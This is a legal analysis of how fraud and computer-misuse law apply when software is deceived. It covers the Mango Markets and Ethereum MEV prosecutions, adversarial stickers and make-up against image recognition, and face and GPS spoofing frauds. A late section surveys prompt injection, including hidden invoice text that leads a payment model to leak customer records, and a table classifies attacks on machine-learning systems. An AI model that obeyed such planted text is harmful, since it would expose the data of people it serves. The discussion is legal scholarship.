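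This part of the opinion resembles Judge Seymour's approach in *Renault v FleetPro*, since both judges ask whether the machine would have produced a different result without the wrongdoing. But Judge Seymour used the comparison to find a misrepresentation, while Judge Subramanian used it only for materiality, and on the wire fraud count the prosecutors still had to show that something was false.

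### Manipulation without a lie

WilmerHale reports that the judge found Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO to obtain the loans. The commodities counts failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place.

An American prosecutor must try a case in a district where an essential part of the crime took place, a requirement known as venue. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and nobody alleged that Mango Markets or the exchanges were in New York. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* describes the two connections that the prosecutors relied on. A company that worked for one of the exchanges had staff in Manhattan who helped to identify the manipulation, and a Mango Markets user in Poughkeepsie, which is in the same district, had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO while the false price signal was in effect. The judge held that neither the detection of the scheme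 nor its effect on the user was an essential part of what Eisenberg did.

Venue failures have milder consequences for prosecutors than failures of proof. The judge vacated the two commodities convictions, which left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute those charges again (Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025)). WilmerHale thinks prosecutors may have been able to charge the manipulation in another district. The wire fraud acquittal, by contrast, ends that charge unless an appeals court reverses it.

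Manipulation law is useful when a machine has been deceived. A prosecutor can rely on the trades' effect on the price and the defendant's reasons for making them, without working out what the defendant told the program or how the program interpreted it. The argument that the software permitted everything is also much weaker. WilmerHale notes that Mango's code mattered to what Eisenberg had represented on Mango's own platform, but not to whether his purchases on the other three exchanges were lawful. The judge assessed those purchases by their effect on the wider market.

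Manipulation is still hard to prove. Prosecutors usually have to show that a price was artificial, meaning it did not reflect legitimate supply and demand, but large honest purchases also move prices. Eisenberg made the proof unusually easy by holding both sides of the same bet and selling within minutes. A case against a slower trader with a plausible reason for wanting the token would be much harder to prove.

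The other limit is that market manipulation law protects only markets. It applies to a manipulated price feed because prices come from trading, but the hotel chain could not use it against a supplier who sends a tracking tag on a trip across town. It also does not help if an AI agent told to make as much money as possible finds Eisenberg's sequence of trades by itself and no human intended the artificial price.

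Prosecutors have tried to use wire fraud law against benchmark manipulation even when the victim was human. Mark Johnson, the former head of currency trading at a large bank, had a client that wanted to buy about 2.25 billion pounds at the market's 3 p.m. benchmark rate. The bank bought pounds beforehand, the rate reached its high for the day at 3 p.m., and the bank made about $7 million. The prosecutors argued that Johnson had implicitly represented that the bank would not deliberately push up the price. He served a two-year sentence before the Second Circuit overturned his conviction in 2025 on a different issue. The pricing information the client had supposedly lost was apparently not a traditional form of property. Eisenberg could not have used that defence, because he took other people's cryptocurrency.

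### The appeal

The government appealed the acquittal. The law allows this after a jury has convicted, because an appeals court that disagrees with the judge can restore the verdict without a second trial. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes the brief that prosecutors filed on 22 December 2025.

The brief begins with the word "borrow", which the judge had thought uninformative. The prosecutors argue that it plainly conveys an intention to repay, usually with interest. They add that the evidence went far beyond the word. The platform's user guide stated that borrowers must pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid. The prosecutors accuse the judge of having "ignored critical evidence".

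The guide is a serious problem for the ruling, which relies heavily on the platform having no rules about borrowing. How serious depends on whether the guide's sentence about keeping a ratio above zero states a duty that each borrower accepts or explains how the software works. A heater's manual might include the second kind of sentence, telling owners to keep the tank above a certain level if they want hot water. If both readings are reasonable, the prosecutors have an advantage, because a court reviewing a conviction must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the jury's verdict.

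They also argue that fraud does not require a contract. The Second Circuit regularly upholds the convictions of people who used promises that appear in no written agreement to persuade others to invest. The argument is generally correct, and it weakens the suggestion that a platform must have terms of service before anyone can defraud it. But in the investment cases somebody made a promise, usually aloud to another person. Eisenberg pressed a button, so the court would still have to decide what that conveyed.

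The prosecutors then argue in their brief that the Mango algorithm was not meaningfully different from the programs that banks use to approve loans or that brokers use to approve transactions. If Eisenberg's conviction could not stand because he dealt with software, they warn, much ordinary bank fraud would become legal. Judge Subramanian did not rule on that ground. A loan applicant who types a false income into a bank's website has given an untrue answer to a question, and nothing in the judge's opinion protects him. The comparison is more useful against lawyers who want to extend the opinion, as some already do. James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer, for example, relied on Eisenberg's acquittal in a case about crypto trading bots (DL News' *Court dispatch*).

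Finally, the prosecutors point out that people controlled the algorithm and could change or pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg's scheme. This is another attempt to find a person behind the machine, and it has the same weakness as the others. Those people stepped in because of what had happened to the platform, and the prosecutors do not claim, as DL News reports their brief, that any of them approved a loan. Their power to intervene does show that the lender was more than ownerless code, which matters if the court wants to identify who was defrauded.

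The defense could answer most of this with the position it took before Judge Subramanian, that the program lent automatically to anyone with enough collateral, whatever the borrower intended, and calculated the collateral's value itself. On that view, the user guide makes no difference to the second alleged lie, because a duty to keep the ratio above zero doesn't include a duty to leave the market price alone. The prosecutors would then have to rest the conviction on the first alleged lie, the false promise to repay.

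Venue may be another obstacle. According to Venable, the wire fraud count had the same weak connection to New York as the other counts, while WilmerHale mentions venue only for the commodities counts. If Venable is right, the prosecutors must also win on venue before the court can restore the verdict.

The appeal appears to still be pending as of December 2026. Eisenberg is serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him over the Mango Markets trades.

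## The Ethereum traders and the data no program checked

On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted James Peraire-Bueno, whose lawyer had relied on Eisenberg's acquittal, and his brother Anton in *United States v. Peraire-Bueno*. Prosecutors had accused them of taking about $25 million from cryptocurrency traders in 12 seconds. Eisenberg could say that he had given Mango Markets no false data, but the brothers had signed a record with two false fields. Clarke acquitted them partly because the program that received the record never checked those fields.

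### The trades inside a block

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger with millions of users and no central operator. It records transactions in batches called blocks. Users called validators run software that checks and adds these blocks, and the network picks one validator at random to propose each new block. Validators must first deposit 32 ether, the network's currency, and can lose part of the deposit for breaking the protocol.

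Traders can profit from the order of the transactions in a block. Suppose someone asks to buy a large amount of an obscure token, which will push up its price. Anyone who sees the pending request can buy the token just before it goes through and sell just after. Traders call this a sandwich and use automated bots for it, because the opportunity lasts only seconds. The original buyer pays more as a result. The brothers' lawyers stressed this in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), which describes the bots as manipulating markets at the expense of less sophisticated users.

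Most validators let specialists called builders arrange the block, using MEV-Boost, an optional program that the research organisation Flashbots introduced in 2022. (MEV stands for "maximal extractable value", the most that anyone can earn by choosing and ordering a block's transactions.) A bot sends a bundle of trades to a builder, who combines many bundles into a block. A relay, a program between the builders and the validators, then gives the validator only a header, a short summary of the block. After the validator signs the header, the relay hands over the full contents. The bots' owners depend on this sequence, because a validator who could read the block before committing to it could rearrange the trades at their expense.

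### Twelve seconds in April 2023

The brothers, both MIT graduates, set up more than a dozen validators. When the network chose one of these validators to propose a block, the brothers sent out eight bait transactions, requests to buy thinly traded tokens. In response, three traders' bots bought the same tokens to resell them once the brothers' purchases raised the price. *Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes an example from the trial in which a bot swapped $2.3 million of a dollar-linked token for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

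The brothers' validator then signed the header with two important fields set to zero. The relay, Ultrasound, released the block's contents without checking those fields. The brothers could now see the bots' trades and change the block. They turned their own purchases into sales and added the new version to the blockchain. They collected about $25 million, and the bots' owners were left with tokens that hardly anyone wanted.

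The scheme involved two kinds of program. The bait targeted the bots, and the relay kept the block closed until the validator signed. No person approved a trade or read the header. According to the defence memorandum, the bots bought their tokens from other users and did not trade with the brothers.

### A jury without a verdict

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. They argued that the brothers lied with the bait, which looked like a request to buy although they planned to sell, and with the invalid signature, which tricked the relay into opening the block.

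The trial took three weeks, and the jurors deliberated for three days, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). In their eleventh note to the judge, they wrote that they were no closer to agreement, and that some had cried and many had not slept. Judge Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025.

The law was as difficult as the technology. DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared* describes a dispute over what the brothers had to know to be guilty. Prosecutors wanted the judge to tell jurors that the two could be guilty even if they did not know their actions were illegal. The defence called this "outrageous" and insisted that prosecutors prove the brothers had acted knowingly, willfully and with intent. Judge Clarke told the jurors that "wrongful means a bad purpose" and that the brothers did not need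 to have known they were breaking the law.

That explanation can't have helped much. The brothers had obviously meant to take the bots' money. Whether this was a bad purpose depended on whether taking money from other people's bots is an accepted part of trading on Ethereum, and the two sides disagreed about that. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* argues that juries need more background on such systems. That might have helped the jurors understand what the relay did, but they would still have had to decide for themselves whether a signature on a header is a promise.

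Prosecutors asked for a second trial, and the brothers asked the judge to acquit them. At a hearing in 2026, DL News reported, the defence lawyer Patrick Looby said that nothing in the bait "made a promise about that relative order" of the trades in the block. He added that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service. Judge Clarke asked about the penalty the brothers had incurred for submitting the invalid signature: "Does that operate like a rule?" Looby replied that it was only a "disincentive".

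The prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, answered that terms of service did not matter because nearly every step had been a trick. She also said the case differed from Eisenberg's. MEV-Boost had published specifications stating that its design was meant to stop validators from modifying blocks, and Flashbots had issued a fix for the bug within 24 hours.

### One effective bait and one ineffective lie

Judge Clarke had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the government, but she still found that prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation. Her reasons differed for each of the two alleged lies.

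The bots traded because of the bait, but the judge held that it contained no misrepresentation. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes another passage, in which she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and compared the case with Eisenberg's.

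This is the less convincing part of the ruling. Eisenberg actually bought the tokens whose price he drove up, whereas prosecutors say the brothers never intended to complete the purchases that attracted the bots. That makes the bait look more like the orders in *Chanu*, the precious metals case. Looby answered that placing the bait was not a promise about the order of trades. His answer is fair but incomplete, because the brothers also changed purchases into sales, and he does not explain why a request to buy does not imply an intention to buy.

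The signed header was false, but the falsehood was not material. According to Chowdhary, Judge Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay released the block without checking those fields, so it would also have released the block if they had been correct. Judge Seymour's test in *Renault v FleetPro* gives the same result, because accurate information would not have changed how the program processed the header.

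Chowdhary summarises the reasoning as a rule that a lie nobody relies on cannot be material. A rule this broad would conflict with the Ninth Circuit instruction on wire fraud, under which materiality does not require proof of reliance. A narrower rule, under which a falsehood sent to a program is material only if it could have changed what the program did, is easier to defend.

### Could the zeros have mattered?

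Under the usual American test, a falsehood is material if it is capable of influencing the decision. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Clarke, used this test in *United States v. Weaver* (2017). Farella Braun + Martel's *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope* notes that she used similar wording in July 2025, before the trial. At first sight, the finding that the zeros had no effect therefore does not settle whether they were material.

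The difference between "could have" and "did" matters when the recipient is human. A loan officer may skip the page on which an applicant lied about his income, but he could have read it. The relay's program that day had no step for checking the two fields, so the zeros could not have influenced it. If the program was the only recipient that counted, Judge Clarke's conclusion follows even under the lenient test.

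That argument treats the program's code as fixed, but courts do not treat a person's carelessness that way. In *USA v. Nicholas Lindsey*, a mortgage fraud case, the Ninth Circuit held that a lender's intentional disregard of information is no defence to wire fraud. A defendant may introduce evidence of general lending standards to show that a lie was immaterial, but not evidence of how an individual lender behaved. If courts applied this approach to relays, they would ask whether relays generally checked those fields, or were supposed to. The specifications and the quick fix would then help the prosecution, and Ultrasound's oversight would matter much less.

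*Lindsey* is not binding in New York, and its reasoning does not fit this case perfectly. Mortgage lending had established standards against which a court could measure one lender, but MEV-Boost was only seven months old when the brothers used it. Still, a court that would ignore a human lender's habit of not reading applications needs a reason to treat a program's failure to check a field as decisive. The best reason is probably that a court can run the program again to see what it would have done, while nobody can know what a careless person would have done on another day.

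The result also depends on how one describes the lie. If the lie was the zeros in two fields, it changed nothing. But a validator's signature could also imply that he will propose the block he has signed. The brothers intended to propose a different block, so on this description their signature was a lie, and it worked because the relay would not have released the contents without a signature.

Critics used the name "honest validator" theory for a similar idea, that validators implicitly promise to behave as the system's designers expect. Judge Clarke did not accept it. She wrote that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design but involved no misrepresentation. Her decision therefore depends on the absence of rules, even for the signature, because a written rule that signing commits the validator to that block would have made the signature a promise.

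One could also object that the relay was not the only program affected. Suppose the zeros made the original block invalid, so that the rest of the network would reject it and accept the brothers' version instead. The zeros would then have been essential to the scheme. But the other programs would have correctly rejected an invalid block, and it is hard to call that deception. Any test that considers only a program's behaviour has this problem, because data can change what a program does without misleading it.

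### Less protection for programs that check less

Judge Clarke's approach replaces reliance, which seems to require a mind, with a change in a machine's behaviour. Its drawback for owners of automated verifiers is that fraud law protects them less when their software checks less.

Suppose the hotel chain's program pays on any reading with a matching order number and ignores the location. The wholesaler's reading falsely places the lorry at the hotel, but an honest reading from the yard would also have triggered the £40,000 payment. The false location had no effect, so on Judge Clarke's reasoning it was immaterial. The same lie would be material if the program checked the location. The chain could answer that the program would not have paid without a reading, and that under its contract any reading implies a delivery, whereas the Ethereum traders had no such contract.

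The main argument for this result is that fraud law punishes people for getting something through a lie, and a lie that no program uses gets them nothing. Online forms often have compulsory fields whose contents nobody uses. Someone who enters an invented telephone number in such a field and then fails to pay a debt may have wronged the creditor, but the false number didn't cause the loss. The US Supreme Court called materiality the principled basis for separating everyday misstatements from fraud. Without that limit, any false entry could turn a dispute about software into a federal crime.

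Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group in Washington, offered a broader defence of the brothers. Its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* argued that a conviction would "massively chill" participation in networks like Ethereum. In the group's view, the strength of an open blockchain is that it can "translate honesty into mathematics and sanction into code", so users know in advance what the software allows and how it penalises violations. If prosecutors add expectations about fairness afterwards, users can no longer work out from the code what they may do.

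The brothers' lawyers made a related argument about fair warning. In *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss*, they wrote that no Ethereum user would have expected criminal charges for thwarting predatory bots, and cited a 2021 news report about a trader who "poisoned" front-running operations for a $250,000 profit.

Coin Center's argument is persuasive where the code does what its designers intended, but much weaker where the code contains a mistake. Ultrasound's operators had overlooked the possibility that validators could leave two fields blank, and the brothers found it first. The penalty in the code was also a poor substitute for criminal law. A validator's whole deposit was 32 ether, then worth well under $100,000, while the scheme brought in $25 million. A penalty that small deters people only if the code also prevents large gains, which it failed to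 do here because of the bug.

The law's treatment of human victims is another argument against the result. In *Weaver*, a vending machine company had given its customers written disclaimers, which its salespeople dismissed as "mumbo-jumbo". Patterson Belknap's *Court Dispenses with Fraud Defense Based on Gumball Victims’ Disclaimers* explains that the disclaimers did not make the company's lies immaterial as a matter of law, because criminal fraud does not depend on whether the victim's reliance was reasonable. If the law still protects customers who ignore a written warning, it seems odd for a business to lose that protection because its programmer forgot a line of code.

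German law has a similar weakness, since the BGH refused to treat tapping a stolen bank card as computer fraud when the reader did not ask for a PIN. A bank decides to leave out that check and can price the risk, but owners who do not know about a gap cannot decide to leave it open or price the risk it creates. A court could ask whether the owner chose not to check something or merely failed to, though it would then have to examine what the programmers intended. This would give up some of the simplicity that makes a test based on the program's behaviour attractive.

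The bots' owners testified that they would not have let their programs make the trades if they had known what would happen next. This testimony shifts attention from the relay to the people who lost money, and it resembles the prosecutors' claim in *Lowson* that Ticketmaster would have refused to sell to Wiseguy. But it proves less than it seems to, because almost anyone who loses money on a trade would have refused it if they had known the outcome, including the people whose orders these bots sandwiched. Ticketmaster's supposed objection was to the buyer's identity, a fact that already existed when it sold the ticket. For their testimony to help, the owners would have to identify something false in the bait at the moment their bots responded. The obvious candidate is that the brothers wanted to buy, which again raises the question of whether a request to buy means anything on a market without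 rules.

The law generally protects disreputable victims from fraud, so the owners' complaint does not fail just because their programs profited from other people's orders. A stronger objection is that they entrusted large sums to software that traded automatically with anonymous strangers. That may be a reason to leave them to their losses in a civil case, but it is a weaker reason in a criminal case, where the court also has to consider what the defendants did and whether others might do it again.

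The acquittal is defensible as far as the zeros go, but the court's reading of the bait is more doubtful. Extending the reasoning about the zeros to every system with an unchecked field would also be a mistake. Where a contract or published rule states what the sender's data will mean, a court can find a material lie in the message as a whole, even if the program ignores part of it. Michael Smith, for example, accepted terms that stated what his fake plays would mean.

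The behaviour test would face a different problem if the verifier were an AI model. Every word of an invoice may affect the model's output, so a harmless false detail, such as an invented job title, could slightly change its chance of approving a payment. If any change in behaviour were enough, nearly every false statement to such a model would be material. A court would need to decide how large a change counts, and whether it matters that a sensible employee would have ignored the detail.

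### The crimes prosecutors did not charge

The Jerusalem Post reported that Judge Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had committed other offences or behaved morally. The money laundering count failed only because it depended on the proceeds of fraud.

Computer misuse law might apply, because the brothers used an invalid header to obtain a block's contents. But the test in *Van Buren* is whether a gate was up or down, and here the relay itself released the contents. Prosecutors would have to argue that the gate was still down even though a bug let in people its designers meant to keep out. The prosecutors in *Lowson* had a clearer barrier in Ticketmaster's CAPTCHAs.

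Market manipulation is another possibility, since Eisenberg's judge found manipulation even though he found no lie. But it might help the bots' owners less than they would like. The commentary *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* warns that intuitions about fairness do not automatically carry over from traditional finance to cryptocurrency. It also singles out sandwiching, the bots' strategy, as a form of MEV that raises legal questions.

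The government is unlikely to revive the fraud charges. No jury convicted the Peraire-Buenos, so an appeals court has no verdict to restore, unlike in Eisenberg's case. Judge Clarke also directed the clerk to close their case. Other courts are free to reject her treatment of unchecked data, which is the view of one trial judge.

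## Altered road signs and disguised faces

The relay in the Ethereum case never checked two false fields, so they had no effect on it. Image-recognition software has almost the opposite weakness, because a change too slight for a person to notice can completely change its result. Someone who knows which change to make can exploit this without tampering with the software.

Computer scientists call an input of this kind an adversarial example. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "stop sign" and "speed limit". Developers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its numerical settings until its answers match the labels, rather than writing rules for telling the categories apart. In 2013 researchers discovered that altering a few pixels in the right way makes such a model give the wrong label. Calo and colleagues, whose 2018 paper was probably the first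 to classify these techniques for lawyers, describe what followed. Attackers found that they could choose which wrong label the model gave. An image designed to fool one model often fooled another with the same task, so they could practise on a public model and attack a private one. Researchers then showed that physical objects work too, fooling face recognition with specially made glasses and a road-sign classifier with stickers.

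In 2018 these attacks were mostly laboratory demonstrations, and a car that also scanned its surroundings with lasers might have recognised the sign anyway. Two years later, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) cited attacks on commercial products. Researchers had used stickers to make Tesla's self-driving system veer off the highway. Others had got ransomware past the antivirus program Cylance by appending harmless code from an online gaming repository.

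### The founder and the shoplifter

Calo and colleagues invent five cases to test the CFAA. In one, an engineer at a driverless car company works out how to deface a stop sign so that a car accelerates instead of stopping. The company's founder takes his own cars off the road and defaces the signs near a rival's plant. One of the rival's cars misses a stop sign, hits another vehicle and injures someone. In another, a woman steals from a grocery store while wearing make-up that makes the store's face recognition system identify her as somebody else, though she still looks like herself to the staff and other shoppers.

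Altering a road sign or disguising a face doesn't involve logging in to anything, so the most promising charge is under the damage provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030(a)(5)(A). That provision requires the accused to have transmitted a "program, information, code, or command".

The word "transmission" fits the founder's case awkwardly, because he changes an object at the roadside and light carries the change to a camera. A prosecutor could say that information passed from the sign to the car, and could cite *United States v. Mitra*, in which a court accepted that a radio signal jamming a police dispatch system was a transmission. But Mitra aimed a signal at a receiver, while a road sign is visible to anyone who passes. Calo and colleagues observe that judges read the statute generously when public safety is at risk, but they think it a stretch to treat a small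 change in the visible world like a flood of data that shuts down a server. Counting the sign as a transmission of information would also mean counting the shoplifter's face as one.

"Damage" is hard to prove because the software in the rival's car is the same before and after the crash. The prosecutor would have to argue that false information about the car's surroundings impaired the integrity of its data. The injury makes the case more serious, but it doesn't prove that impairment.

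The defence can argue that nobody needs "authorization" to be seen by a car's camera, which takes in whatever is beside the road. In *United States v. Kane*, a man found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a particular order made it declare him the winner. The court refused to apply the CFAA because he had not bypassed any security protocol. But under the damage provision, it is the damage that must be unauthorised, and no car company agrees to have its detector misled. If a prosecutor could establish transmission and damage, they would probably succeed on authorization.

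Calo and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the statute applies, but that it would almost certainly apply if the founder had broken into the rival's cars and altered their software to cause the same crash. They also imagine a violent man who buys a television advertisement containing a sound that people would not recognise as meaningful, but which makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location. This case fits the statute's wording better because the sound is a command and the man has transmitted it.

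Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) point out in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that this analysis omits the CFAA's separate fraud provision. The provision would add little here. The founder wants a crash and is not trying to obtain anything from the car. The shoplifter does obtain groceries, but by carrying them out of the shop, and it is hard to say that she accessed the camera system by walking past it.

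### Eight kinds of attack

Siva Kumar and colleagues worked through the problem more systematically. They imagined an attacker who legitimately subscribes to an online image recognition service. Its terms of use, modelled on Google's, forbid reverse engineering, disruption and copying. They then asked whether eight kinds of attack would violate the CFAA's damage provision or its basic access offence, which is obtaining information by unauthorised access. American appeals courts disagreed about the access offence at the time. On the narrow reading, a user had to bypass a technical barrier, while on the broad reading it could be enough to break the terms of use. The answers that Siva Kumar and colleagues reached were these:

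| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Model inversion: recovering private features of the training data through queries | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing: copying the model through queries | No | Possible | No |
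| Reprogramming: making the model do a different job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning: contaminating the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply chain: tampering with a model as others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software exploits: using bugs in the underlying code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adversarial examples belong in the first row, the only one with three "no" answers, because the attacker doesn't bypass a barrier, break any of the assumed terms, or corrupt or delete files.

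The middle "no" depends on the terms they chose. A service could easily forbid misleading inputs, and an evasion attack would then be at risk too on the broad reading. The damage column is harder to defend. In the reprogramming example, researchers used special images to make a classifier count squares. This left the model as intact as an evasion attack does, yet Siva Kumar and colleagues say it impaired the system's integrity. If an unintended answer counts as damage, it is difficult to see why a wrong answer doesn't.

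Siva Kumar had taken a different view two years earlier. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), written with different colleagues, suggests that stickers on a stop sign could count as code that damages a driverless car, and that the same could apply to a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a higher amount. A prosecutor would hardly need that argument for the cheque, because the forger is after money and the paper predicts a wire fraud charge alongside the CFAA one.

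### Trick questions after *Van Buren*

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and it did in *Van Buren*, adopting a test of whether a gate is up or down. The broad column of the table is now mostly obsolete, except for whatever the Court's footnote about contracts leaves open. The decision settled less about the stop sign than it might seem to, because *Van Buren* concerned access and the founder's case depends on transmission and damage.

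In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research under the CFAA. This helps researchers who use stickers to test detectors, but companies can still bring civil suits under the Act, and the department can withdraw the policy.

Legal writers have since turned to prompt injection, in which someone words a request, or plants text for a model to read, so that the model disregards its restrictions. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that this can be unauthorised access, because an AI company's content restrictions are a closed gate made of code and the user deliberately gets round it. Kilovaty compares it to SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands to reach records they aren't allowed to see. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) disagrees, using the example of a user who asks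 for a password-cracking tool, doesn't get it, and then asks for a sample to use in a cybersecurity class. It argues that this is hard to call hacking, since the user has only asked a question that the model will answer.

The second view is more convincing for ordinary chatbots. Their refusals come largely from training, which makes certain answers unlikely but does not lock any part of the system. Kilovaty recognizes this difficulty and cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump". A longer article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), proposes ways to limit prosecution to harmful and dangerous cases.

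The comparison with SQL injection works better when a model controls access to something. If white text on an invoice makes the hotel chain's payment model send out customer records, the sender has obtained data that was closed to him. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, worries that text planted for AI agents escapes cybercrime law because the attacker needs no stolen password or phishing link. That seems too pessimistic for the customer records, but it is a fair worry if the text only leads the model to make a payment it was entitled to make, because the text has not bypassed any access control.

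### Wigs, stolen photographs and false locations

Real defendants have used much cruder methods than adversarial examples. Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, using personal details from the dark web. The state agency could not process a claim until ID.me, a private company, verified the claimant's identity. Jaklitsch wore a large, curly orange wig to verify fake driving licences from several states, according to The Daily Beast's *Jersey Guy in Wig Duped ID.me Facial Recognition Software*. The agency approved dozens of his claims and lost at least $3.4 million.

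Prosecutors charged wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, and a judge sentenced him to six years and nine months for this and a separate loan fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* describes the victims as the government and the people whose identities he used. Prosecutors identified no official who had been fooled by his wig. The only people known to have examined his identity checks worked at ID.me, and they reported him.

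If the photographs on the fake licences showed Jaklitsch in the wig, the software matched his face to them correctly, and the deception was in the documents.

A similar fraud took place on a Hong Kong building site, where workers scanned their faces when they arrived and left, and the contractor paid wages according to the record. ICAC's *Eight months' jail for beating facial recognition system* (2025), from the city's anti-corruption agency, explains how a senior foreman, Tang Yu-ching, got wages for six workers who did not have to turn up. His accomplices replaced the six registered face images with that of another foreman, and the system recognised him each time he scanned his own face for them. Tang pleaded guilty to fraud, and the magistrate said that he had conspired to deceive his employer, which had paid out over 250,000 Hong Kong dollars. The face scanner was only the means of deceiving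 the employer, much as Ticketmaster's website was only the means in *Lowson*.

In Shanghai, a group got past the face check on a government tax platform so that a shell company could issue false invoices worth 500 million yuan. They bought high-definition photographs of strangers and used an app to turn them into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then sent the video to the platform in place of the camera's picture (*Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, South China Morning Post). Yuan (2021) reports that the people who defeated the face check were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information. That offence concerns their use of other people's data, so the court did not have to decide whether a machine can be deceived, which is disputed in China.

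The technique has since become easier. In a 2026 case, a court in Changsha jailed a university student for one year and ten months after he used AI-generated face videos to reset victims' payment passwords, as Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports.

American prosecutors have also brought charges over faked GPS locations. Two men allegedly sold more than 800 ride-share drivers hacked phones and apps that reported false locations, including an app called "Screwber". They were charged with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers* presents customers and other drivers as victims. In a Massachusetts case, nineteen people allegedly used stolen identities, bots and location spoofing to exploit ride-share and delivery companies'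 systems. Prosecutors again charged conspiracy to commit wire fraud, as well as aggravated identity theft. Two of the defendants pleaded guilty to the conspiracy charge (U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Plead Guilty in Nationwide Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud Scheme*).

Taxi drivers at New York's JFK airport must wait in line until an electronic system calls them to pick up passengers. Two men allegedly hacked that system and took money from drivers to let them skip the line. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Arrested For Conspiring With Russian Nationals*. So prosecutors charged fraud when a driver's phone sent a false location to a dispatch program, and computer crime when somebody broke into one. In practice, they seem to draw the line between tricking and hacking roughly where Calo and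 colleagues found it in the statute.

Wire fraud law works in these cases because all of the defendants wanted money. It would be little use against a founder who only wanted a rival company's cars to crash.

### Cotton in the air samplers

China's highest court has approved a much broader approach to physical interference. In February and early March 2016, officials in Xi'an tampered with air quality monitoring equipment 28 times. Li Sen, who headed a district monitoring unit, stuffed the sampling devices with cotton and had three subordinates do the same (Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018)). The equipment then analysed air filtered by the cotton, and the system sent the figures to a national centre, which published them in real time.

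The court convicted the officials of damaging a computer information system. According to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the court treated the sampler as an integral part of that system. It also relied on an official interpretation of the criminal law, under which interfering with environmental sampling and severely distorting the data counts as disrupting a computer system. The offence did not require anyone to believe the false figures, although people did read them. The Supreme People's Court published the decision in December 2018 as Guiding Case 104, a model for other courts.

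*Criminal Law Qualitative Analysis of Interference Sampling Behavior in Environmental Monitoring*, a Chinese article, mainly objects that the computer itself had worked perfectly. It argues that the courts have confused a system that cannot operate normally with one that cannot achieve its purpose. The objection is a good one, because a thermometer held over a candle is still working normally. The article also accuses the courts of letting the official interpretation displace the statute.

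The same is true of the tracking tag that a courier carries to the hotel without the furniture, and of the price feed, a kind of sensor, that Eisenberg moved with real trades. If a sensor is part of the computer and a false picture of the world counts as damage to it, all of these acts become computer crimes, and the founder's use of stickers clearly would too.

### Make-up at the airport

If an American court held that defacing a stop sign to mislead a car violates the CFAA, a good deal of harmless behaviour would also be criminal. Calo and colleagues ask how the next court could acquit someone who wears make-up at an airport so that the government's security cameras fail to recognise her. On the same reasoning, wearing a T-shirt printed with a pattern that confuses cameras would be a federal crime. Physical harm does not reliably separate these cases from the stop sign, because a misled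 car may hurt nobody and the CFAA does not always require harm when the computer belongs to the government and serves national security.

The CFAA also punishes attempts, which makes this worse. A person who wears such make-up all day might be attempting to damage every camera she passes, and the founder might be attempting to damage every car that goes by, including those with human drivers.

The damage provision's requirement of intent does not separate the woman at the airport from the founder. She intends the camera to misidentify her just as much as the founder intends the car to misread the sign. Their motives differ, but the provision does not make motive relevant.

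The narrow reading avoids these results by leaving dangerous tricks to other laws. This matters little for Calo's two main characters. The shoplifter has committed theft whatever the camera recorded. The founder has tampered with a traffic sign that isn't his and caused an injury. Laws on traffic, property and personal injury covered such conduct long before driverless cars existed. Siva Kumar and colleagues also note that victims can often sue for breach of contract or under other state laws.

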